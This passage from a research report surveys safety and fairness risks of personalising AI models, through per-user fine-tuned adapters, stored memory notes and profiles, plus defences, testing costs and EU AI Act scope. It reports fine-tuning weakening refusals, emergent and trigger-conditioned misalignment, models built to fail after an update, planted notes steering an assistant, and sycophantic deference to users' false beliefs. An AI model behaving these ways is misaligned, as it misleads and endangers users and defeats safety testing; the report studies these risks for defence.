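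None of these experiments used one person's emails or chats. A personal history is usually much smaller than these datasets, so training on it might change the weights less. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), a paper about training models on individuals' texts, cites evidence that low-rank training disturbs a model's existing behaviour less than full fine-tuning does, but that the model also learns less. Low rank alone is not enough protection, though, because every fall in the table above came from a LoRA adapter.

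### When a narrow habit spreads

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause a model to misbehave on subjects unrelated to the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define this effect, emergent misalignment, as an increase in misaligned behaviour that occurs outside the subject of the training and does not come from a loss of ability.

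*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by Woodruff, describes the closest case to personalisation. Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. None of the training answers was harmful, but the model then gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard test questions. Similar training on popular tastes led to notably fewer misaligned answers.

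Woodruff trained the model to state odd tastes as its own, as a model would if it learned to imitate its owner. An adapter could instead be trained on answers that Ben found useful, which might include no such statements even if he loves out-of-tune recorder solos. The result therefore doesn't mean that people with odd tastes would get evil assistants. It is more worrying for Gwern's guardian angels than for an adapter that learns someone's preferred email style.

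*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment tends to spread more to prompts that are closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations. In tests with 822 prompts, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the malice of the trained model's answer averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Recasting the same content in a different format, for instance from advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

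Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on good answers to the same prompts, which caused almost none. Harmless personal data may therefore weaken refusals without causing emergent misalignment. But a service can't assume that every user's data is harmless, since a user's history might include scams, cruel jokes or bad medical advice.

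A small amount of bad material can also have effects that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that contained fish also contained something poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the question mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on a mixture of insecure code and good conversation similarly seemed almost entirely safe until a prompt resembled the code examples.

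A personal history is full of such cues. If Ben's worst emails are all about his neighbour, his adapter might behave badly only when he mentions the neighbour. No standard test would mention the neighbour, so a tester would have to write questions based on Ben's own data to find the problem.

### Safety losses in personal reward models

Only one of these studies, *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), trained separate models for individual users. It compared eight ways of predicting which of two answers a person would prefer, including a single reward model for everyone, a separate reward model for each user, a shared model that took the user's ID as input, and retrieval of the user's past choices. Retrieval did no better than chance, probably because the 7-billion-parameter model it relied on was too small to learn from the examples.

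The study used three datasets. In Reddit TL;DR, five people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. Personal-LLM used eight existing reward models as stand-ins for users. P-SOUPS used simulated users with deliberately opposed tastes in expertise, detail and style.

To test for side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well, trained it further on each user's choices, and ran it on RewardBench. This benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Before the extra training, the model was right 92% of the time on safety and 84% on reasoning. The table gives its accuracy afterwards:

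| Dataset | Pairs on which users disagreed | Safety, one model per user | Safety, one model for all | Reasoning, one model per user | Reasoning, one model for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 49% | 93% | 87% | 84% | 83% |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 82% | 70% | 77% | 58% |

The paper reports a decline of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, which it calls a "personalization tax". In the detailed results, however, the personal reward models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. The 20-point fall was on ordinary chat. The personal models lost most where users disagreed most, and lost nothing on the Reddit summaries.

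The name "personalization tax" is also a little misleading, because the model trained on everyone's pooled choices lost more than the personal models on every dataset. Training on contradictory choices seems to have done more damage than training on one person's consistent choices. The study shows that further training on preferences can erode safety judgements, but not that separate weights are worse than shared weights trained on the same data. A service that kept the shared model fixed and used notes would avoid this training.

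The test also covered only reward models, which score answers. An assistant trained with a reward model that judges safety poorly could behave badly, but Dong and colleagues did not train any assistants. The personal reward models became worse at judging safety only on the two synthetic datasets.

### Defences for millions of adapters

A service can limit how an adapter changes the model. One method, SafeLoRA, subtracts the model's weights before safety training from its weights after it. The difference gives the directions in which safety training moved the weights. If an adapter's change to a layer departs too far from these directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part of the change that lies along them, called its projection.

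SafeLoRA needs no training or data, but it can remove some of what the adapter was meant to learn. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to a small Llama model trained on science questions, the share of its answers that were harmful fell from 10.8% to 6.0%, but its accuracy also fell, from 55.4% to 46.3%. With one Qwen model on the same task, both safety and accuracy got worse. SafeLoRA might similarly remove part of Ben's style from his personal adapter.

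Other methods repair a finished adapter, again without training. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes one that keeps the adapter's size and structure, so the service can load it as before. Seth and colleagues tested a related patch that takes seconds to apply. At ten seconds each, patching a million adapters would take one processor about 116 days, a small expense for a large company. The patch raised the refusal rate in their worst case from 13.6% to 68.0%, still below the original 78.1%. A training method that protects refusals as the model learns reached 89.0% but took hours. It would replace the adapter's ordinary training, so the service would pay only for the extra computing time. Seven other protective training methods barely improved on having no defence.

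Whether a limit on training prevents misalignment may depend on which part of the model it restricts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of internal directions during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while applying the same restriction to the weight updates had no effect. It is unclear whether one such block would protect every user, since Li and colleagues found that directions taken from a model trained on one dataset could make a model trained on another worse.

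Mixing safety examples into each user's training data is simpler. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that methods designed to stop models forgetting old tasks preserved safety across three kinds of training data and three model families. If the extra examples lengthened Salemi and Zamani's 16 minutes of training per adapter by a tenth, a million adapters would need about 27,000 more processor-hours. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that good examples can hide a problem from standard tests without removing it. Screening out harmful text is also only a partial solution, because harmless-looking examples that reduce safety pass through toxicity filters, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out.

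Automated testing of every adapter is relatively affordable. If each adapter answers Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 1,840 questions in 300 tokens apiece, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, generating the answers costs about 55 cents per adapter, or $550,000 for a million adapters. Judging the answers costs extra. Dennis and colleagues' nightly consolidation cost about $5 per user, so generating answers to test each new version would add roughly a tenth.

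Such a test provides limited assurance. If an adapter answers all 1,840 test questions safely, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 600 questions of that kind. If the test wrongly flags 1% of safe adapters, it produces 10,000 false alarms per million. An expert who spent an hour on each adapter would need more than 500 working years to review a million of them. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes having an AI agent do the review by investigating the training data and the resulting model, then rating the risk from 0 to 10. An agent could also write questions based on each user's data, though this would cost more than using a fixed list.

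Continual training makes earlier safety test results out of date. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately built models that passed standard safety tests but behaved badly after a single update on harmless data. This is little evidence of how often it happens by chance, but it shows that passing a test cannot guarantee safety after the next update. If a model trained on every token Anna typed, as Gwern proposes, she would never be using the version that someone had tested.

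Checks outside the model avoid much of this. A filter with fixed weights can screen every user's requests and answers, whatever their adapters have learned. The service can test the filter once for each release, and its running cost depends on the number of requests, not the number of adapters. But the filter catches only what it can recognise, and a general one might well miss unlawful lending advice. The service could also send sensitive requests to the shared model without the adapter. When Anna asked about medicines, she would lose her preferred style but get the model the developer had tested.

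### EU rules for modified models

The EU's AI Act normally requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, although companies that release a model under an open-source licence may be exempt. Providers of the most capable models are not exempt, and must also test for serious risks and report incidents. Whether these duties apply to personal adapters depends mostly on who trains the adapters.

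If a model's original provider trains adapters for individual users, those adapters probably count as part of the existing model. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidance, later fine-tuning by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider's existing duties would continue, but this does not mean it would have to test each user's version.

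A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company doesn't know and can't estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of $10^{25}$ for one with systemic risk.

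Training a personal adapter for sixteen minutes on an A100 takes at most about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the lower threshold. A million adapters together would exceed that threshold, but each modifies the original model separately, so adding up their compute would be an unusual reading of the rules. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

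The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have materially changed a model's capabilities with fairly small datasets. Such datasets can also materially change a model's safety. In Seth and colleagues' study, training a LoRA adapter for one pass over harmless code cut refusals by 64.5 points. That training would use too little computing to meet the threshold at which a company becomes a provider.

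## Safety risks of keeping a user's history in context

A service that leaves a model's weights alone keeps the model its developer tested, but the answers still depend on what the model reads. Let $c$ be a user's stored history, and let $h(x,y)$ mark harmful answers as before, but now wrong ones too. Adding the history changes the risk by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, c)}\big[h(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]\Big].$$

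The weights $\theta$ are the same in both terms, but the difference between the terms can be large, and either positive or negative. Researchers estimate it by giving a model the same requests with and without information about a user.

### How a remark becomes a standing rule

Suppose Anna, who is allergic to nuts, tells an assistant that she can eat marzipan because it is only sugar. The assistant replies that marzipan contains almonds, but software that extracts lasting facts about her still saves the note "Can eat marzipan". Two months later she asks for help with a birthday cake, the software retrieves the note, and the model suggests a marzipan topping. Nothing in the context shows that the note came from a mistake the assistant had corrected. A second note about her allergy might not help, because the marzipan note looks like an exception to it.

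In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant's notes carry a user's mistaken claims into later conversations. In each of 1,600 tasks, a scripted user made a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat with an assistant that could write its own notes. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new one, so the claim could carry over only through the notes. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right, and the assistant saved this as the user's preferred method. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for a client, the guide told the client to catalogue every item.

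The study covered 16 models, each running in two different assistants. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it and 35.6% where it had not, averaged over measures such as siding with the claim and treating it as fact. The assistants chose what to save, so part of the gap may arise because the saved claims were already more persuasive, but the gap was still 28.4 points when comparing runs of the same task. Newer models do much better overall. In one assistant, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But in the newest models of four families, the rate was still 40.8% when the assistant had saved the claim, compared with 16.8% when it had not.

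Much of the damage happens when the assistant writes the note. In 38.8% of runs, the assistant gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by recording an opinion as a background fact, and in 25.0% it left out where the claim came from. Saved claims also affected later questions in other domains, where the failure rate rose from 17.8% without a saved claim to 43.4% with one.

A note planted by someone other than the user can persist in the same way. An assistant that reads Anna's email and also writes notes about her may read a message designed to make it save a false fact or an instruction to always recommend a particular shop. If the software saves this, it appears in later conversations as if Anna had said it, and deleting the email does not delete the note. Mao and colleagues did not test planted notes, but a system that drops the source of a quarter of its users' claims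 may well drop the source of a stranger's claims too. Gwern's conjecture that personal weights would resist such instructions remains untested.

An error normally ends with the conversation it occurs in, where the user can see the remark that caused it. If the error is saved, it recurs in later conversations that don't show the remark, after the user has forgotten making it. If a saved claim were relevant to 20 later conversations, the 24-point gap for the newest models would mean failures in about five more of them. The error could also spread if the software wrote new notes based on answers that had relied on the old one.

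### Opinions, flattery and factual errors

Putting a user's profile in context can make a model more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users, containing doubtful claims about facts, morals and the users themselves. Because agreeing with a user is often right, the study counted agreement as a failure only when the claim called for correction or qualification. Without any personal information, failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

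Other conditions show that the content of the profile matters. Somebody else's profile barely changed the failure rate, and a 32,000-token conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. Placing that conversation between the user's own profile and the message reduced the profile's increase in failures to 2.42 points. Models also follow stated preferences less as other text accumulates, so long contexts seem to weaken both the useful and harmful effects of a note about the user.

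Agreement with a user's opinions is the hardest kind of agreement to judge, because the user may want answers that fit their views. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with a user profile, with memories retrieved from past conversations, with both, and with neither. An AI judge scored how well each model avoided drifting towards the user's preferences, with 100 meaning no drift. A profile lowered the score from 76.2 to 10.3 for GPT-5.4 and from 55.1 to 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Retrieved memories alone lowered the scores less, to 72.9 and 44.8. When the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers reversed too.

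These drops somewhat overstate the harm, because the judge compared each answer with a general one and could mark down adaptation the user would have welcomed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they measured may be desirable, depending on what the assistant is for.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested 18 models on questions with objective answers, with notes of the user's beliefs in the context. The median model deferred to those beliefs in 97.8% of cases. With the notes removed, five of the models failed in about 30%. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause failure, and they counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. GPT-5.2, the best model, failed in 59% of cases by that rule but 36% on a single attempt. The comparison with and without notes is good evidence that the notes cause the problem, but the rates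 do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

Flattery is easier to identify when the user has plainly behaved badly. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead of invented ones. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot, an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as flattering if it did not even suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from them:

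| Model | Flattering answers, no history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the models, a short profile did far more harm than the conversations it came from, possibly because only the profile came with an instruction to personalise. Some of the effect did not depend on personal information, since unrelated synthetic conversations also raised flattery by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1, the newest model, did not become more flattering, so developers may be able to train this problem away.

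Jain and colleagues also had the students rate how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average with the two models tested. But when a model correctly inferred a student's politics, its explanations moved closer to the student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

For factual errors, a test can check answers against a known truth. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a multiple-choice question on the same matter. They measured how often a model that had been right with no context switched to the user's wrong answer. The moral questions had answers on which people strongly agreed. The results for GPT-5.2 were:

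| What the model had | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| No context (variation between runs) | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

Zep, MemOS and Mem0 are commercial memory systems that extract notes from conversations. Their notes raised factual errors by only a few points but sharply raised errors on moral questions. The full conversation raised errors much less than the notes did, probably because it included the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the moral error rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% when the assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, but it fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the criticism. Mem0 evidently recorded what users said about themselves and discarded most of the assistant's replies. In the marzipan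 example, the correction would have stayed in the notes if Anna had replied, "Oh, then I can't eat it."

Users can also misremember past conversations with an assistant. The model may then confirm a memory that its store does not contain, which *OP-Bench* (2026) treats as a separate kind of sycophancy. If Anna says, "You told me last week that pecans were fine," the model should check its records before agreeing.

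### When a true fact distorts the answer

Accurate notes about a user can also cause errors, so correcting every mistaken note would not make memory safe. Irrelevant personalisation happens when a true fact about the user changes an answer that should not depend on it. Suppose Anna, who is allergic to walnuts, is studying chemistry and asks which cooking oils contain the most polyunsaturated fat. Walnut oil belongs near the top of the list, so the model would be wrong to leave it out because of her allergy. Leaving it out would be right if she had asked which oil to put on a salad.

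Wang and colleagues tested whether models refer to the user when a question has nothing to do with who is asking. They scored answers from 0 to 100, where 100 means no unnecessary reference to the user. With a user profile in the context, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 97.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 86.3, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. With retrieved memories and no profile, all 13 models scored at least 84.8. The retrieval system first decided whether a question needed any memories, whereas the profile was always in the context.

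Most of these references waste the reader's time but don't make the answer false. On standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3 percentage points. In open-ended advice, however, personalised answers also omitted options that would have been useful to the person. Adding a profile reduced the share of these options that GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned from 86.5% to 46.9%. A user would find the omissions hard to notice because the answer doesn't show what it left out.

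In *PersistBench*, irrelevant notes affected answers in anywhere from 4% of cases for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. Often, the note was loosely related to the question by theme, or the model applied a fact about the user to somebody else. The oil question and the allergy are loosely related because both concern food.

True memories can also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five models harmful requests with and without ordinary memories of a person's hobbies, work and plans, none of them false or malicious. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memories and 24.5–29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 9.0% to 21.4–30.9%. In one example, memories of hiking trips made a dangerous request look like a question about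 campfires.

The effect was strongest when the memories matched the subject of the request. Retrieval selects the memories most similar to a request, so it tends to find the ones that make the request look innocent.

### When knowing the user makes an answer safer

Personal information can reveal dangers that aren't apparent from the request alone. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but risky for a particular group. For example, instructions for a three-day fast could be dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

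Suppose 2% of the people who ask an assistant about fasting take insulin. Without notes on its users, an assistant that gives everyone plain instructions puts 20 in every 1,000 at risk. If it refuses everyone, it protects those 20 but turns away 980 others. With complete and accurate notes, it can send the 20 to a doctor and help the rest. But if the notes record insulin use for only 14 of them, an assistant that assumes everyone else doesn't take insulin still puts six people at risk. The assistant can therefore use notes to add caution, but they are a poor reason to remove a warning that everyone would otherwise get.

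The benefit also depends on what a service stores. Claude leaves out health topics by default, which protects privacy but means the insulin may be missing from its context.

Several benchmarks now test whether models can use such facts. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), an image and a question look harmless until the evaluator knows the user's age, health or emotional state. The models are not given that information and are tested on whether they recognise that it is missing. *PReMind* (2026) puts personal facts in the model's memory and adds visible hazards to the scene. It reports that models built only for safety overlook the personal facts, and that models built only for personalisation miss the hazards.

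Accurate notes can also correct errors. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, when the user had been right in the earlier conversation, the notes corrected 38% to 43% of the models' wrong answers on science and medicine and 72% to 87% of those on moral questions. The models got few answers wrong to begin with, so these percentages rest on small numbers. The results suggest that models rely heavily on their notes, whether the notes are right or wrong.

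Information about a user's distress could lead a model to recommend help that it would not otherwise mention. But *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that even a brief description of a user's emotional state can change how sycophantic a model is. A user who is frightened by a symptom may need the model to answer more gently without agreeing with them more readily.

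### What reduces the risk

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that its notes are information to weigh. Bensal and colleagues added a warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions, which cut errors on moral questions with Mem0 from 41.0% to 26.5%. The warning also lowered accuracy on a separate recall test from 73.6% to 72.6%. Mao and colleagues told one model, MiniMax-M3, to treat every note as unverified. Failures on questions in the same domain as the claim fell from 36.3% to 27.8% in one assistant and from 37.9% to 29.4% in the other.

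A warning is only text, and the model may not follow it. The model also shouldn't treat every note as mere information, because some notes, such as "use metric units", are instructions Anna wants it to follow. The software needs to distinguish instructions she has given from sentences it found in her email. For actions such as payments, it could require her confirmation whatever the notes contain.

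This requires a record of where each note came from. A safer version of the marzipan note would be "Anna said she could eat marzipan; the assistant replied that it contains almonds." Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries of about the same length that preserved both sides of the conversation. Errors on moral questions fell to 12.8%, and recall improved slightly, to 75.7%. This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, because it made answers safer without making the memory less useful. But the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as a history grew.

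A service can also reduce the risk by saving less. In tests by Mao and colleagues, a strong instruction against saving the claims lowered failure rates by about six percentage points, roughly to the level of runs in which nothing had been saved. A weak warning lowered them much less. Once a claim was in the notes, asking the assistant to correct the note worked better than taking the claim back in conversation.

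Retrieving fewer notes reduces failures but can remove the benefits of memory. Pulipaka and colleagues included a note only if its numerical similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. At the strictest setting, irrelevant personalisation fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97%, which removed nearly all the benefit of memory. Having another model select the notes cut irrelevant personalisation from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful notes only from 19% to 27%, but it hardly changed sycophancy. This makes sense because a relevant note can still be wrong. For example, a note that the user can eat marzipan is relevant to a question about a birthday cake even if the note is false.

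Models can be prompted to consider whether personal information is necessary before they answer. When Wang and colleagues tried this, Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The prompt worked less well for sycophancy, where GPT-5.4 Mini's score rose from 20.3 to 48.0, compared with 99.5 when it had no personal information.

Deference to a user's false beliefs is difficult to train away, partly because a model still needs to change its answers in response to good information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that the internal components behind this deference also matter for updating on evidence in general. Training a model to resist its context could therefore make it worse at using accurate notes about the user. Optimising for user satisfaction would not solve the problem either. *Personalization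 Methods Should Address Sycophancy Risks to Improve LLM Alignment* (Tolety, Mika and colleagues) argues that it teaches models to agree with users.

A more direct check is to answer the request twice, with and without the notes, and look for a reason for any difference. Anna's allergy explains why walnuts would disappear from her recipe, but not why walnut oil would disappear from her chemistry answer. The same comparison could expose a planted note that keeps steering her towards one shop. It roughly doubles the computation for each answer, so a service might reserve it for health, money and actions that are hard to undo. The software also cannot always prefer the answer without notes, because that answer could be dangerous for someone who takes insulin and asks how to fast.

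## Fairness between users and the limits on personalisation

Comparing an assistant's answers with and without notes can show whether personalisation helps one user. The operator of a service with millions of users also needs to know whether personalisation helps some of them and harms others.

### Three standards of fairness

"Fair" could mean that everyone gets the same answer to the same question, that everyone gets an equally good answer, or that personalisation leaves no group worse off. Let $Q_g$ be the average quality of the answers that group $g$ gets without personalisation, and $Q'_g$ the average with it. For all users $u$ and $v$ and all groups $g$ and $h$, the three standards are

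$$p(y \mid x, u) = p(y \mid x, v), \qquad Q'_g = Q'_h, \qquad Q'_g \ge Q_g.$$

The earlier case of terse, balanced and detailed answers shows how giving everyone the same answer conflicts with giving everyone an equally good one. If everyone gets the balanced answer, 49% of users get their favourite, worth 10 to them, and 51% get their second choice, worth 6. Giving everyone their favourite makes the answers equally good and leaves nobody worse off, but the answers then differ. A service could also equalise quality by giving everyone their second choice, but the 49% would then get detailed answers, worth 6 to them instead of 10, and nobody would gain.

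Personalisation can also raise average quality while leaving one group worse off. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant to explain a letter from the tax office. Of these, 800 are native speakers and 200 write in a second language. In both groups, half want an expert explanation and half a plain one. An explanation at the right level is worth 10 points, one at the wrong level is worth 2, and one in between is worth 7 to everybody. The assistant guesses the level from the way people write, and it guesses correctly for 90% of the native speakers. But it treats the second-language writers' simple sentences as a sign that they know little, so it gives them all the plain version, which suits only half of them. Compared with giving everyone the in-between explanation, this raises the overall average from 7 to 8.56 but lowers the second-language writers' average from 7 to 6.

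| What the service does | Native speakers | Second-language writers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-between explanation for everyone | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.00 |
| Guess the level for everyone | 9.2 | 6.0 | 8.56 |
| Guess only for native speakers | 9.2 | 7.0 | 8.76 |

Guessing for everyone raises the overall average by 1.56 points but lowers the average for second-language writers by one point. A guess that is right with probability $p$ improves on the in-between explanation only if $10p + 2(1-p) > 7$, so $p$ has to exceed 62.5%. If the service stops guessing for the group it misreads, no group's average falls and the overall average rises further, but the groups remain 2.2 points apart. The service could close that gap by denying native speakers the better answers, which helps nobody, or by asking people which version they want, which could raise everyone to 10.

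The service would find the problem only if it compared the right groups. If both groups had the same mix of ages, a breakdown by age would show every age group gaining an average of 1.56 points. Group averages also hide individual losses. Under either kind of guessing, 80 native speakers get the wrong level and fall from 7 points to 2.

### Common preferences and long histories

Shared weights favour people with common preferences, because ordinary preference training scores an answer by how many people prefer it and mostly ignores how strongly they do. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes annotators who split 60 to 40 between direct answers and answers with careful caveats. A model trained on their choices will be direct, so 40% of users will get the style they like less. These losses add up across preferences.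 If users split 60 to 40 on three unrelated matters, such as directness, length and formality, a default that follows the majority on each will match all three preferences for only 21.6% of users and none of the three for 6.4%.

The same groups may also lose out repeatedly. Gârbacea cites findings that the opinions models express correlate up to 0.3 points higher with those of liberal, educated, Western populations than with those of other groups, and that models describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. These findings date from 2021 and 2023, so they are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its present size.

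Personal weights favour people with long histories, as the tests of private adapters suggested. How much data a person needs depends on how unusual they are. Suppose someone wants answers that differ from the default by $d$ words, and each past example reveals this wish with a random error of variance $\sigma^2$. The default has a squared error of $d^2$, and an estimate from $n$ examples has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$, so the estimate is better only when

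$$n > \frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 200 words, someone who wants answers 100 words shorter than the default needs more than 4 examples, and someone who wants them 25 words shorter needs more than 64. People with unusual tastes, whom the default serves worst, can therefore benefit from a fairly short history.

Developers can reduce the data needed from each person by sharing more between users. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained a reward model made of several components, with a small network that sets how much each component counts. To fit a new user, they adjusted only that network, using 50 examples, which is still a lot to ask of a casual user. Accuracy on the new preferences rose by 25.81 points when training had kept the components distinct, and by 9.57 points when it had not. In another test, keeping the components distinct lowered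 overall accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

Expensive methods such as nightly consolidation also favour people who can pay for them.

Personalising through runtime context requires little data, but it works better for people who can describe what they want. In tests with simulated users, Singh and colleagues' training removed nearly all of this advantage, but a service gets this benefit only if it trains its own model to learn from people who show their preferences without stating them.

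### Names, dialects and stated identities

Information about a user can also lead a model to treat them as a typical member of a group. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) tested this by changing only the user's name in otherwise identical requests and having a language model compare the answers. Average quality hardly differed between names associated with different genders and races. Differences that reflected a harmful stereotype appeared in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% for older models on some tasks. For example, when a user asked for "ECE" projects, the model suggested projects in early childhood education if the user had a woman's name and in electrical and computer engineering if the user had a man's name.

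Those two answers could be equally well written, so a test of average quality would miss the problem. A rate of 0.1% is still around a million answers in every billion. The study also varied little besides the user's name, and assistants in 2026 hold far more information about their users.

A service cannot fix this by deleting names from its notes, because the way people write also identifies them. Also in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models a line of text from the defendant in an imaginary murder trial and asked them to sentence the defendant. The models chose death 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard American English. The experiment shows that dialect alone can change a model's judgement, although the models are no longer current and sentencing a defendant is unlike ordinary assistant use. Gârbacea adds that software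 can infer political views, health and sexual orientation from seemingly harmless preferences.

When users state an identity, they have at least chosen to mention it. If Ben writes that he is Jewish, the model should probably use that fact when he asks for a Friday evening menu, but it should not use it when he asks for help with a spreadsheet. Even for the menu, his identity is weak evidence of what he eats, since many Jewish people do not keep kosher. A note that reads "keeps kosher" is more useful and leaves less room for stereotyping. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that profiles listing details such as age, region and schooling did not improve assistants' answers. Notes about a user's preferences are generally safer than notes about their identity.

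### The argument against an average user

Gârbacea argues that developers should have models learn each person's preferences instead of training them towards a single pooled set. The argument begins with Arrow's theorem, a result in economics which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once. Gârbacea concedes that the theorem does not formally apply to reward models, but uses it to make the looser point that any way of combining conflicting preferences favours somebody. That seems right, but personalisation does not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to choose a default for new users and the rules that apply to everyone.

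Gârbacea's main claim is that personalisation is a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. People with minority preferences would get better answers, and the majority would keep the answers they already like. This is true if the service has accurate information about what each person wants. The tax letters show how the claim fails when the service infers preferences instead, because the group whose preferences it gets wrong would have been better off with the default.

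There is some evidence that minorities gain the most when the information is good. Balepur and colleagues' persona training helped most with personas drawn from the losing answers. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on the LaMP benchmark, but that figure is not broken down by social group, and in Salemi and Zamani's results, gains on LaMP depend heavily on the method.

Several of Gârbacea's replies to critics are persuasive. In response to the objection that most users are already satisfied, Gârbacea argues that they have nothing to compare their assistant with, and that high average satisfaction can hide users who are served badly. Gârbacea also responds to the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn, arguing that only some preferences last and that a system should treat these differently from the rest.

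The reply about manipulation is weaker. Critics worry that a detailed profile of a person will reveal to the model which arguments and emotional appeals work on them. Gârbacea responds that forcing everyone to use a model built for the majority is also manipulation. But a profile makes it possible to exploit a person's particular weaknesses, which a model built for the majority does not do.

Gârbacea recommends context for immediate needs and training for stable, long-term preferences, partly on the grounds that prompts change a model's surface behaviour more easily than its reasoning.

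### Competition between providers

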